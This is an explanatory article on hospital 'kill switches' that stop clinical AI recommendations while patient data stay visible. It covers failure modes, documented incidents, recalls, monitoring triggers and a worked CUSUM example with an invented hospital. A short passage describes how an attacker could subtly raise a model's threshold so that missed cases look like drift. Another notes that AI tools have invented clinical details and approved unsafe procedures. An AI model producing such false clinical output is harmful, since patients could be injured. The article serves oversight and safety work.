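# Switching off a clinical AI's recommendations and falling back to data display

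## What is switched off and what stays on

Many hospitals run software that analyses patients' records and advises staff, for instance that a patient may be developing sepsis or that a drug dose needs to change. The part that gives this advice, as an alert, a ranked option or a drafted order, is the *recommendation feature*. It can fail while the rest of the record system still works. The hospital then needs to stop the advice but keep the blood results, vital signs and notes on the screen, because staff need them to treat patients. A *kill switch* stops the recommendation feature at once for all its users or a defined group of them. A named person on duty, the *designated lead*, has the authority to use it.

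The process typically starts with a warning sign, such as a jump in the daily number of alerts. The designated lead judges that staff should no longer rely on the AI's advice and switches it off. A nurse who then opens a chart still finds the temperature, blood pressure, laboratory results and medication list in their usual places, but there is no sepsis alert, and the column for the AI's risk score is empty or gone. In this *data-display-only mode*, the software still shows patient data but gives no recommendations, alerts or AI-generated scores. Nurses and doctors again use the data to work out who may have sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that responds better to earlier treatment.

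The Health Sector Coordinating Council is a US coalition of care providers, manufacturers and insurers. Its *Health Industry AI Cyber Governance Framework Implementation Guide* (2026) includes the kill switch among the immediate steps after an AI incident. Staff use it, or a manual fallback, to take the AI out of the clinical workflow. A recommendation feature has several parts, so what "out of the workflow" means depends on which of them stop.

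### From data feed to record

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes a working feature in enough detail to follow each step. Its model, COMPOSER, estimates sepsis risk in two emergency departments at the University of California San Diego.

The software uses messages about admissions, discharges and transfers to keep a current list of patients. Once an hour, it collects their vital signs, laboratory results, age, sex, other illnesses and medications from the record. The model, a neural network, uses these data to score each patient's risk of developing sepsis within the next four hours. If a patient's data differ too much from the cases in the model's training set, the software marks the case "indeterminate".

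The AI flags a patient when the score passes a threshold that people choose. The San Diego team set the threshold to reach a *sensitivity* of 80%, meaning that the AI flags 80% of the patients who have sepsis. In earlier work, about 20% of the patients flagged at that setting had sepsis. A lower threshold would catch more patients with sepsis but raise more false alarms.

The software then writes the score and the main reasons for it into a flowsheet, a table of timed entries in the patient's record. If the score is above the threshold, an alert appears when a nurse opens the chart, unless the patient has left, is receiving only comfort care, or has already had the hospital's standard sepsis treatment. The nurse can record one of three answers in the chart: there is no sign of infection, treatment is already under way, or the doctor will be told immediately. More than half of the answers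 were the last of these.

At San Diego the alert leads to a conversation between nurse and doctor. Other products add an order set, a prepared group of tests and drugs that a clinician can order together. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) describes sepsis alerts that link directly to an order set, which opens once the clinician ticks a box. The review also covers models whose output reaches staff through dashboards, ranked worklists and messages to a response team.

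| Link | In normal running | In data-display-only mode |
|---|---|---|
| Data feed | Carries vital signs, results and medications to the chart and to the model | Stays on for the chart |
| Model | Computes a risk from the data | Stops, or runs out of sight |
| Score | Appears in the record with its main reasons | Disappears from view |
| Threshold | Determines which scores lead to an alert | Has no effect on what clinicians see |
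| Alert or suggestion | Reaches clinicians as a pop-up, list entry or message | Stops in every channel |
| Order set | Opens from the alert | Stays available for clinicians to open themselves |
| Record | Holds patient data, past alerts and staff's answers | Stays on |

The score is easy to overlook. The San Diego software writes it into the flowsheet, which then triggers the alert, so a hospital that suppressed only the pop-up would leave the score in place. A nurse who sees a high score there has in effect received the recommendation. A worklist that still ranks patients by risk after the pop-ups have stopped also conveys the recommendation. Switching the software to data-display-only mode therefore has to remove the model's output everywhere it appears.

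The model itself may keep running in *silent mode*, in which it processes live data and the software records its output without showing it to clinicians. Boussina and colleagues used a silent period before launch, when physicians reviewed the output in real time and the team adjusted the algorithm in response. *Forecasting ICU Acute Kidney Injury with Actionable Lead Time* proposes the same arrangement for a kidney-injury model, partly to watch for *drift*, a change over time in the data, or in how data relate to outcomes, that makes a model less accurate. After a switch-off, engineers can use silent mode to test a repair on real patients' data without affecting anyone's care.

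The Health Sector Coordinating Council wants staff to preserve the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), configuration and logs as evidence before anyone starts repairs.

### Overrides, rollbacks, downtime and retirement

An *override* is one clinician's decision to set aside one recommendation for one patient. *When AI Becomes Extra Work* (2026) points out that a clinician whose patient the AI has flagged as high risk must often check the underlying data, acknowledge the alert and record whether they agree. An override doesn't change the alert for the next patient, so if a hospital relies on overrides during a fault, each clinician has to discover the same error separately, and some will miss it.

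European Union law treats overruling an AI system's output and stopping the system as separate powers. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's text, the people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output in a particular situation. They must also be able to interrupt the system through a "'stop' button or a similar procedure".

Many hospitals let staff mute alerts for a time. At San Diego, an answer of "no infection suspected" silences the alert for 8 hours, and either of the other answers silences it for 12. Muting differs from switching the feature off because staff do it in response to a single alert, and it ends automatically, without anyone deciding that the feature is sound. It can also make a model less useful. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* modelled muting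 for a commercial sepsis model and found that the model's ability to tell patients with sepsis from the rest fell to 0.53, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This was probably because early false alarms silenced later alerts, closer to the onset of sepsis.

A *rollback* returns the hospital to an earlier, validated version of the model or its settings, and recommendations continue. The Health Sector Coordinating Council expects a rollback plan with every deployment. A rollback is a good remedy when a new version caused the problem. If the incoming data is at fault, the old version receives the same bad data, and a rollback may change very little.

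*Downtime* is a period when the record system itself is unavailable, so staff lose the data display as well. It is far more demanding for a ward than data-display-only mode, and rehearsing for it does not count as rehearsing for the loss of recommendations. In its guide, the council asks for both downtime drills and manual fallback procedures in the tests before a system goes live.

Retirement permanently removes an AI tool from use. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* reports that one large health system has retired some AI tools and replaced others with better versions. *AI RMF Core* (2023), part of a voluntary framework for managing AI risk from the US standards institute NIST, calls for procedures to phase out AI systems without increasing risk. A kill switch turns a tool off without settling whether it will be retired. Amusa and colleagues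 list a sepsis model that its hospital deactivated temporarily during the COVID-19 pandemic. For AI in pathology, *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends temporary suspension when safety is under threat. It also recommends validating the system again before reactivation if a change in equipment or software warrants it.

*AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) advises hospitals to plan, before deploying a tool, how they would pause or disable it, and to prepare a substitute workflow so that work can continue for as long as the tool is offline.

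Some AI systems not only give advice but also send messages, change records or place orders in a series of steps. Removing a pop-up would not cancel an order that the software had already placed. The Health Sector Coordinating Council wants these systems to have a further control that can interrupt a sequence partway and hold the remaining actions for a person to review.

The term "off switch" can also mislead because *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) uses it for frontline clinicians' refusal to engage with a tool they find burdensome or unfit for purpose. Clinicians make that decision individually, and no control in the software corresponds to it.

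### Safe state and graceful degradation

Safety engineers have terms for what a kill switch does. A *safe state* is a condition that people or automatic controls put a system into when it can no longer be trusted, because continuing would be riskier. *Graceful degradation* is the loss of functions in a planned order, so that the most needed ones keep working during a fault.

A safe state or a safe fall-back state can still carry some risk. The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262, which FAME's *Safe state* (2025) cites, requires only an operating mode "without an unreasonable level of risk". Electropedia's *safe fall-back state* (2017), an entry in the international electrotechnical vocabulary, describes a safe state that a system reaches by giving up some of its functionality. Data-display-only mode fits this description because the system stops giving recommendations but still shows the data.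 Whether it is the right safe state has to be decided for each product, since clinicians lose different support when a dosing tool or a sepsis alert is switched off.

### A running example

The hospital in this example is invented, and so are all its figures. They supply the numbers for the later calculations.

The hospital's sepsis feature scores 200 patients a day, of whom 4 develop sepsis. When it works normally, it sends 20 alerts a day, each for a different patient, and catches 3.2 of the 4 on average. Its sensitivity is therefore 80%, the same as the San Diego setting. The other 16.8 alerts are false alarms, so 16% of alerts are right, a little below COMPOSER's 20%.

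Then suppose the laboratory switches its results from milligrams per decilitre to the molar units common in Europe. A normal creatinine, a measure of kidney function, goes from 1 to about 88, so if the model is still set up for the old unit, a healthy kidney looks like a failing one. Lactate often rises in sepsis, but a worrying lactate of 36 becomes 4, which looks harmless. The same change can therefore cause both more false alarms and more missed cases. Alerts rise to 30 a day, and the feature now catches only 2 of the 4 patients with sepsis, a sensitivity of 50%.

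Data display is a usable fallback here because the chart prints the unit beside each result, so clinicians can still read the results correctly. If the laboratory had sent wrong values, rather than correct values in a new unit, the chart would have shown the same errors that went into the model, even with the recommendations switched off.

A sepsis work-up is the tests and early treatment that patients get when clinicians suspect sepsis. With recommendations off, clinicians in the example start work-ups on 1.8 of the 4 patients who have sepsis and on 6 who don't.

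| Per day | Feature working normally | Feature after the unit change | Recommendations off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged, or given a work-up | 20 | 30 | 7.8 |
| With sepsis, caught | 3.2 | 2 | 1.8 |
| With sepsis, missed | 0.8 | 2 | 2.2 |
| Without sepsis | 16.8 | 28 | 6 |
| Share of sepsis cases caught | 80% | 50% | 45% |

If the feature were switched off while it was working, the hospital would catch 1.4 fewer sepsis cases a day. Once the unit change has broken it, switching it off would mean missing only 0.2 more cases a day, or one patient every five days, and 22 fewer patients a day would be wrongly suspected of having sepsis. The decision then depends on how much harm a false alarm does compared with a missed case.

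The table also simplifies by comparing alerts in the first two columns with work-ups in the third, as if staff acted on every alert and never suspected sepsis without one. At San Diego, nurses said they would notify a doctor in about 55% of cases, and an experienced nurse may well spot a septic patient the software has missed.

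## How clinical AI goes wrong after deployment

A recommendation feature can pass its tests before launch and still fail later, because laboratories change their codes, vendors update software and the mix of patients shifts. Whether a kill switch helps depends largely on how suddenly the failure starts and whether staff can see it. Staff soon complain about a flood of absurd alerts, but few notice when an alert stops appearing.

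| Failure | How it starts | What staff see | How long it can stay hidden | Does a kill switch help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | At once | No alerts | Days to years | Little, since the advice has already stopped |
| Corrupted input | At once | Odd alerts, or too few | Hours if alerts surge, years if they stop | Yes, if the chart is still right |
| Bad update | At once | Odd alerts, or too few | Hours if alerts surge, years if they stop | Yes, until a repair or rollback |
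| Drift | Over weeks to years | A gradual loss of reliability | Months or years | Yes, once the advice is bad enough |
| Wrong output from a language model | One answer at a time | A fluent answer that looks like the correct ones | Until someone checks it against the record | Only if errors are frequent or share a cause |
| Deliberate compromise | When the attacker chooses | Possibly nothing | As long as the changes stay small | Yes, if the attack reached only the model |

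In an outage, the recommendation feature stops while the record system keeps running. A kill switch then has no advice to stop, but it can still be useful if it also displays a notice. Without the notice, clinicians who expect an alert for every septic patient may take no alert as a sign that a patient is well. Corrupted input is data that are wrong, missing or in a form the model can't read correctly, like the new laboratory units in the running example.

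### Missing alerts and excess alerts

Some of the best-documented failures are older than today's AI. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) investigated four faults in alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*. The alerts followed hand-written rules, but they depended on drug codes, test results and software upgrades, as a machine-learning model does.

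One alert reminded doctors to test thyroid function every year in patients taking amiodarone, a heart-rhythm drug that often disturbs the thyroid. In November 2009 the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, and nobody updated the rule. Patients already on the drug kept the old code, so doctors still got alerts for them but not for new patients. Because the alert applied only after a year of treatment, the fault had no visible effect for the first year. The number of alerts then fell slowly as new patients replaced old ones. Wright discovered the fault by chance in February 2013, when he was demonstrating the alert and it did not appear. The hospital fixed it the next day. Over those three years the alert had appeared 23,519 times instead of the expected 33,293.

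The team then plotted the daily counts of all 201 active alerts and found that a reminder to test two-year-olds for lead had failed for 850 days, starting in 2009. Someone had added conditions about the child's sex and smoking status but left the values blank, which made the rule false for every child. The team estimated that the hospital lost about 208 alerts a day, or 176,708 in all. The number of children affected was much smaller, since the same alert can reappear whenever someone opens the chart. The staff's change log did not record the change, and the automatic log was faulty, so the team had to restore old backup tapes to find the cause.

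A small code cleanup in a software upgrade made reminders appear for the wrong patients. Reminders for a mammogram and a Pap smear appeared in the chart of a healthy two-month-old boy. The system produced 1.24 million alerts in a period when the team would have expected about 381,000. Users reported the problem immediately, and the hospital fixed it within a few days.

The fourth fault began when a server restarted and a separate drug-classification service stopped classifying any drug as an antiplatelet, the group of clot-preventing drugs that includes aspirin. The alert then recommended an antiplatelet for every patient with coronary artery disease, including those who already took one. Users complained almost at once, but the fault lasted 19 days and caused 69,592 excess alerts while staff investigated. A kill switch would have helped most with this fault, because the hospital knew the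 alert was wrong long before it found the cause.

An off switch would not have helped with the amiodarone and lead alerts, which had already stopped firing. Routine monitoring of alert counts could have caught the lead fault early, but the amiodarone count fell so gradually that monitoring might have taken a while to detect the problem.

Wright, Ai and colleagues, in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (2018), collected 68 cases of malfunctioning alerts from 14 US sites. The most common causes were mistakes in building a rule (14) and in designing it (11), followed by new codes and defects in the record software (10 each). Six cases involved a change in the values themselves, such as when a record system began to store weights in kilograms instead of pounds. The rule had never worked properly in 37 cases and broke later in the other 31.

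Of the 68 faults, 33 made alerts appear when they shouldn't have, and 18 stopped alerts from appearing when they should have. The count of missing alerts is probably too low, because users reported 37 of the faults, and they are much more likely to report an unwanted alert than a missing one. At one hospital, an outside service that advised on imaging orders lost its connection to the record for four days. Its alerts fell from more than 1,000 a day to zero, but nobody complained, and the failure was found by automated monitoring.

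Alerts can also go silent because people switch them off and don't turn them back on. At one hospital, a staff member was supposed to enable a flu-vaccination alert each season, but in two separate years that person was on leave and the alert never came on. A hospital runs the same risk if it uses a kill switch without making someone responsible for turning the recommendations back on.

Similar malfunctions still tend to occur across hospitals, according to *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025). Machine learning may make them harder to spot, because a model that has lost one of its inputs may still produce plausible scores, whereas a rule that checks for drug code 40 either finds it or doesn't.

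### The Michigan sepsis alerts

In spring 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital was using a sepsis model from Epic Systems, a large US supplier of health record software. Nurses reported that the model was producing too many alerts. In April, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the hospital stopped the alerts.

Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* why the hospital's AI committee, which one of them chaired, made that decision. The pandemic had changed who was in hospital, which changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. The model had learned the old relationship, so it was now raising false alarms.

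*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the model's alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. It used the same threshold at all four and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

| Week, by days from the first COVID-19 case | Patients in the 24 hospitals | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
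| 21 days before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 days after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the first and fourth rows, alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. Cancelled operations explain part of the change in the last column, since the patients who stayed away were healthier than those who remained, but their absence can't have increased the number of alerts. Even if all 953 earlier alerts had come from the kinds of patients who remained, the share would have risen only to 14%. The hospitals must also have had more patients whose data triggered alerts.

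These figures cover all 24 hospitals, so they don't show how many alerts Michigan's own nurses received. Wong and colleagues didn't measure the alerts' accuracy, and some of the extra alerts may have correctly identified very sick people. The hospital could still have had good reason to stop them, because even accurate alerts can disrupt care when resources are short. Hospitals had also designed their response to sepsis around bacterial infections, so it might not have suited patients with COVID-19.

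The surge didn't reveal that the model also missed sepsis cases. DHInsights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* describes Michigan research on almost 40,000 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019, in which the algorithm missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Those stays came before the pandemic, so COVID-19 can't have been the cause. Nurses noticed the excess alerts within weeks, but measuring the missed cases took a formal study. According to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, Epic says that studies in clinical settings found better outcomes with its model, and that a second version performs better.

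Drift is usually slower than it was in Michigan, which Finlayson and colleagues call an extreme example. A hospital may merge with rural clinics and start to treat a different population, or doctors may record sepsis more often because insurers reimburse it differently from other causes of death. In Becker's Hospital Review's *AI brings new risk to clinical decision support tools, quality leader warns*, Gena Lawday, the chief quality officer of UVA Community Health in Virginia, said clinicians may see a gradual decline rather than a clear failure, leading to missed deterioration or unnecessary tests.

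For most causes of drift, Finlayson and colleagues recommend retraining or recalibrating the model. In their checklist, they mention temporary deactivation only for unexpected events such as a new disease. This makes sense when a hospital catches drift early, because it can prepare a repair while the model is still useful. If the hospital catches it late, the model may already be doing more harm than good, and the hospital faces the same choice as Michigan did.

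### Single wrong answers

Language models, which write summaries, notes and answers in ordinary prose, can work as designed and still give a doctor a false answer. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes a study of a generative AI tool built into the patient record. Doctors found it easy to use, but it regularly invented clinical details and ignored most of the record. Electronic Health Reporter describes a test by ECRI, a US patient-safety nonprofit, in which a chatbot approved placing an electrosurgery electrode over the patient's shoulder blade, which could cause burns.

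An error like this doesn't show up in an alert count, and clinicians may have little reason to suspect it. Joyce and colleagues warn that the output of these tools looks authoritative however uncertain it is, which encourages people to rely on them too much.

Switching the tool off for everyone is rarely the right response to one bad answer, but it makes more sense when errors become frequent or share a cause, for instance after a vendor replaces the underlying model. Switching it off doesn't remove text that clinicians have already accepted into their notes. If a summary wrongly stated that a patient had no allergies and a doctor copied it into the chart, data-display-only mode would still show the false statement, which would look like any other patient data.

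Clinicians usually deal with a single bad recommendation by overriding it, but that can be hard in practice. Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, described a case like this to Scientific American. A few years ago an elderly woman arrived in the emergency department with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's AI flagged possible sepsis. The charge nurse, who directs the other nurses on a shift, told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required.

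Hart saw that the woman had a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, and he warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give the fluid anyway because of the alert, but Hart refused. A doctor who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, which raised her blood pressure without adding fluid. The hospital wouldn't discuss the case, but a spokesperson said that AI "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgment.

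The alert may well have been right about sepsis, but the standard treatment was dangerous for a woman whose kidneys couldn't cope with it. Hart's override was a better remedy than a kill switch, which would have removed the alert for every other patient in the department as well. But Hart had an obvious physical sign to point to and still needed a doctor's support. In the running example, the broken feature raises 28 false alarms a day, and a hospital can't rely on its nurses to get every one of them overridden.

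### Deliberate compromise

An attacker could alter the model, its threshold or the data it receives. Attacks don't appear among the causes of the 68 malfunctions that Wright and colleagues collected, so those cases don't show how long an attack might go unnoticed. Staff would probably report a clumsy attack the same day if it set off many alerts at once, but a more careful attacker could raise the threshold slightly, and the extra missed cases would look like drift.

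The kill switch works well if the attack affected only the model. If the attacker has also changed laboratory results or medication lists, the data display is unsafe too, and the ward needs its downtime procedures. The attacker could also compromise the switch if it runs on the same system.

Wicklund, an editor at the trade publication HealthLeaders, reported in January 2026 that ECRI's list of technology hazards for the year included cybersecurity risks from older medical devices. He also wrote that experts were concerned about "digital darkness", when a hospital suddenly loses access to its technology.

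### Tools that hospitals have withdrawn

Hospitals have also withdrawn tools when there was no emergency. In 2023 UC Davis Health in California introduced BioButton, a chest sensor that tracked heart rate, temperature and breathing, in its bone marrow transplant unit. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative there, told Scientific American that the alerts were vague and often not useful. She said nurses spotted the sickest patients much faster than the device did. UC Davis stopped using it after about a year and said the alerts had no clear advantage over existing monitoring.

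*The pilot we killed* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Nebraska Medicine ended a trial of an AI tool for its cancer registry after the tool's accuracy levelled off near 80%. In November, *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying* (Bruce, 2026) described health systems that were dropping tools because patients ignored them or Epic had made them redundant. These tools included Renown's AI fall cameras.

*Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* reports that the University of Wisconsin's health system had retired two models by 2022. One predicted busy days in an emergency department so that managers could call in another doctor. Patient numbers then grew, the hospital increased its regular staffing, and the prediction was no longer useful. The health system uses "retirement" only for tools that worked until they were no longer needed, and treats removal because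 of errors separately.

UC Davis, Nebraska and Wisconsin could take their time over these decisions, but a hospital whose AI has a dangerous fault must act quickly. Some hospitals now prepare for that. *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems* (Bruce, 2026) reports that leaders at Parkview Health and elsewhere want a kill switch designed before a tool launches.

### Recalls and unreported failures

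Nobody knows how often clinical AI fails. Recalls provide some of the most reliable numbers, but they cover only products that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates as medical devices. In a recall, the manufacturer may remove the device or correct it, for example with a software fix.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that 60 of 950 AI devices had been recalled, some more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. Of these, 109 concerned errors in diagnosis or measurement, and 44 concerned delayed or lost functions. Manufacturers began 79 of the recalls within a year of the device's clearance. When the study ended, 108 remained unresolved, 20 after more than three years. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's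 numbers.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a somewhat lower rate, with recalls for 43 of 903 devices. The median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days. Manufacturers recalled 7.8% of the devices that had no clinical performance study and 2.6% of those that had one, though these percentages rest on only 17 and 13 recalled devices. Among the recalled devices, 12 had reports of problems with how people used them, and 11 had reports of software problems.

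Recall data may leave out many bad updates. In *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025) analysed 162 recalls. Manufacturers attributed 68 to software design but only seven to software changes, and another 37 were still under investigation. Manufacturers can also fix a fault with an ordinary software update, which Lee and colleagues counted only if it was labelled a recall.

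The recall figures are most informative about radiology, which accounts for 692 of the 903 devices that Ren and colleagues studied. Many tools that write notes or handle administration fall outside the FDA's authority, as Joyce and colleagues point out, so their failures never enter the recall database.

In 2026, ECRI surveyed 124 people about a wider range of AI tools. Most were leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. Over the previous year, 31% had encountered AI output that they believed was incorrect or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine per cent, or about 11 people, reported an error that had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey shows that many of the people responsible for safety don't know whether their hospital's AI has made mistakes. It doesn't measure how often AI output is wrong, because it counted people rather than outputs. ECRI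 notes that healthcare has no central system for tracking such errors, and it now accepts reports of them through its own reporting network.

Many failures probably go unreported. Patients often don't know that AI played a part in their care, and Joyce and colleagues add that staff may attribute an AI-related event to something else. In Boston, Wright and colleagues found that users often knew about faulty alerts while software developers and safety leaders mostly didn't. They also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the doctors who oversee a hospital's clinical software, and 27 had experienced at least one malfunction. None was totally confident that their hospital would catch every fault before it reached users. The sample was small and the officers chose whether to respond, so the survey can't establish a national rate.

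Some hospitals don't have a complete list of the AI they use, and a designated lead can't switch off a feature that the hospital doesn't know it has. Wisconsin's committee acknowledged that it might not know about models embedded in larger products when vendors don't advertise them as algorithms.

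## Signals and thresholds for switching off

The designated lead can act quickly only if the hospital has agreed in advance on *triggers*, the conditions that oblige or permit the lead to switch the recommendation feature off. Some triggers are single events, such as proof that someone has tampered with the model. Others are statistical, such as a change in the daily number of alerts that is larger than chance would explain. Hospitals also rely on reports from clinicians and vendors, who may notice a problem that nobody is measuring.

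| Trigger | Examples | What the lead checks first |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Serious harm traced to the tool, wrong-patient data, confirmed tampering, a recall notice | Whether the event is real and concerns this tool |
| Statistical | Alerts, missed cases or input data beyond their limits | Whether the measurement itself is right |
| Reported | Complaints from clinicians, a jump in overrides, a notice from the vendor | Whether the logs support the report |

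### Events that are serious enough on their own

One case of wrong-patient data is enough to justify switching off the recommendations. If the software calculates a patient's sepsis score from someone else's blood results, the fault lies in how it matches data to people, and nobody can tell which other scores are wrong until engineers find the cause. The lead also has to check that the chart shows the right patient's results. If it doesn't, the data display isn't safe either.

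Confirmed tampering is similar. In its implementation guide, the Health Sector Coordinating Council warns that poisoned data may have delayed and subtle effects, such as a gradual loss of accuracy for particular groups of patients. A lead who waits for visible errors could wait a long time. With a recall notice, the manufacturer has already identified a problem, so the lead mainly has to check whether the hospital runs the affected version.

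Harm to a patient is harder to judge. Even when working normally, the sepsis feature in the running example misses 0.8 cases a day, or nearly 300 a year, and some of those patients will be harmed. If every missed case were a trigger, the lead would switch the feature off almost daily. Harm makes sense as an immediate trigger when staff can trace it to a cause likely to affect other patients, such as a dosing tool that reads pounds as kilograms.

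### Complaints, overrides and vendor notices

Clinicians' complaints about a model can be accurate and still call for a smaller change than switching it off. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) reports pilots of MedLog, a standard format for recording every use of a clinical AI model. One pilot covered BEACON, a model that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure in the intensive care unit of the University Hospital of Bern. Clinicians said it raised too many alarms just after admission. Data from the log confirmed that 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour, when doctors are usually watching the patient closely anyway. The hospital suppressed the alarms from that hour and kept the rest.

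The same log showed that BEACON's risk scores fell as a patient's laboratory results got older, a fault that staff couldn't see at the bedside. Among patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours, the average score was 0.18 when the last result was under 2 hours old and 0.01 when it was over 22 hours old. A falling score might have reassured a doctor even though it only meant that nobody had taken blood recently.

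A jump in overrides suggests that clinicians have stopped trusting the tool. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) includes override frequency among the measurements that hospitals should track. But clinicians may also ignore alerts that they consider accurate. In another MedLog pilot, with only 15 patients at a hospital in Ho Chi Minh City, clinicians were more likely to ignore alerts about patients with the most severe tetanus, even though they increasingly judged alerts to be accurate as the disease got worse. They may already have known how ill these patients were.

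A low override rate doesn't prove that a tool is sound. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026), eight people who report X-rays at two NHS trusts each accepted or rejected an AI's findings on 180 chest X-rays over ten sessions. At one trust, the fitted trend in readers' agreement with the AI rose from about 70% to just over 80%. The study had no confirmed diagnoses to compare with, so it's unclear whether the readers had learned when to trust the AI or had stopped checking it carefully.

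Vendors sometimes learn of a fault from another customer before the hospital notices it. The Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends contracts that require vendors to notify the hospital within 2 to 24 hours, depending on severity. It also warns that an update can reset security settings to their defaults, so notice of a routine update is a good reason to watch the tool more closely for a while.

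### Warning limits and stop limits

A hospital can set two limits for each measurement. When the measurement crosses the *warning limit*, someone has to investigate, but recommendations continue. When it crosses the *stop limit*, the designated lead has to decide whether to switch the recommendations off. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends defining both limits in advance. It gives no universal numbers because the right limits depend on the task and the laboratory.

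Some loss of accuracy is normal, so a small decline should cross only the warning limit, not the stop limit. The same article cites a study of 128 combinations of models and datasets from several fields, in which 91% got worse over time.

An alarm on a dashboard that nobody reads is useless. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Stanford Health Care avoids this. Its monitoring plans specify what staff measure, when they review it, who must act if it changes and what that person should do. The plans cover whether the system is running properly, remains accurate and still benefits clinicians and patients.

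Hospitals often have to write such plans themselves. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review which found that only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment. Amusa and colleagues note that the FDA and the European authorities say monitoring is important but don't specify how to detect a decline.

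### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

*Input monitoring* checks the data entering the model. In the running example it would be by far the fastest method, because a simple range check on creatinine values would catch the laboratory's change of units within hours. The Bern scores are a reason to check the age of each result as well as its value.

But inputs can change without making the model worse. Luis and colleagues' software marked 78 of 898 chest X-rays as unusual, mostly because of real image problems such as poor positioning or an implant, but this doesn't show whether the AI misread them. Dolin and colleagues recommend separate statistical tests for a change in the data and for a loss of performance. New imaging equipment can also change the inputs, and the Royal College of Radiologists' guidance, *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices*, has an appendix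 on updates to the scanner or the AI software.

*Output monitoring* tracks what the model produces, such as the number of alerts a day or the average score. It doesn't need diagnoses, so it can work in near real time. But it can't show whether extra alerts are correct, and it would miss a fault that replaced good alerts with an equal number of false ones.

*Outcome monitoring* compares the alerts with what happened to the patients, and is the only method that can measure sensitivity directly. It needs a *label* for each patient, meaning a confirmed answer such as "this patient had sepsis". Labels arrive late, and the alerts can change them.

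### The cumulative sum chart

The hospital in the running example normally averages 20 alerts a day. If alerts occur independently, the daily counts follow a Poisson distribution, and about one normal day in six has 25 alerts or more. After the unit change, the average is 30, but some days will still have 24 or 27.

A limit on single days deals badly with this. If the hospital waited for a day with 40 alerts, it would almost never have a false alarm but would take about three weeks on average to notice the fault. The *cumulative sum chart*, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, is faster because it adds up evidence from several days.

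Each day's count *x* is more likely either under normal running, with a mean of 20, or under the fault, with a mean of 30. The log-likelihood ratio measures how strongly the count favours the fault:

LLR = ln (probability of *x* under the fault ÷ probability of *x* under normal running)

For two Poisson distributions, most of the terms cancel:

LLR = *x* ln(30/20) − (30 − 20) = 0.4055*x* − 10

A day with 25 or more alerts gives a positive number, and a day with 24 or fewer gives a negative one.

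If the hospital knew the day on which the fault might have started, it could add up the ratios from that day onwards. Since it doesn't, it uses whichever starting day gives the largest sum. It doesn't have to try every day, because the best sum up to today is yesterday's best sum plus today's ratio, unless yesterday's sum was negative, in which case it is better to start afresh today. Resetting the total to zero whenever it would fall below zero has the same effect:

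S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + LLR(t))

The alarm sounds when S rises above a limit, *h*. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) explains that this works because the total of the ratios falls before the change and rises after it. Without the floor at zero, a year of normal days would push the total so far down that a new fault would take months to bring it back up.

In a hypothetical week at the hospital, the warning limit is 3 and the stop limit is 6. The laboratory changes its units on day 4.

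| Day | Alerts | LLR | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | −2.30 | 0 |
| 2 | 26 | +0.54 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 21 | −1.49 | 0 |
| 4 | 31 | +2.57 | 2.57 |
| 5 | 27 | +0.95 | 3.52 |
| 6 | 33 | +3.38 | 6.90 |

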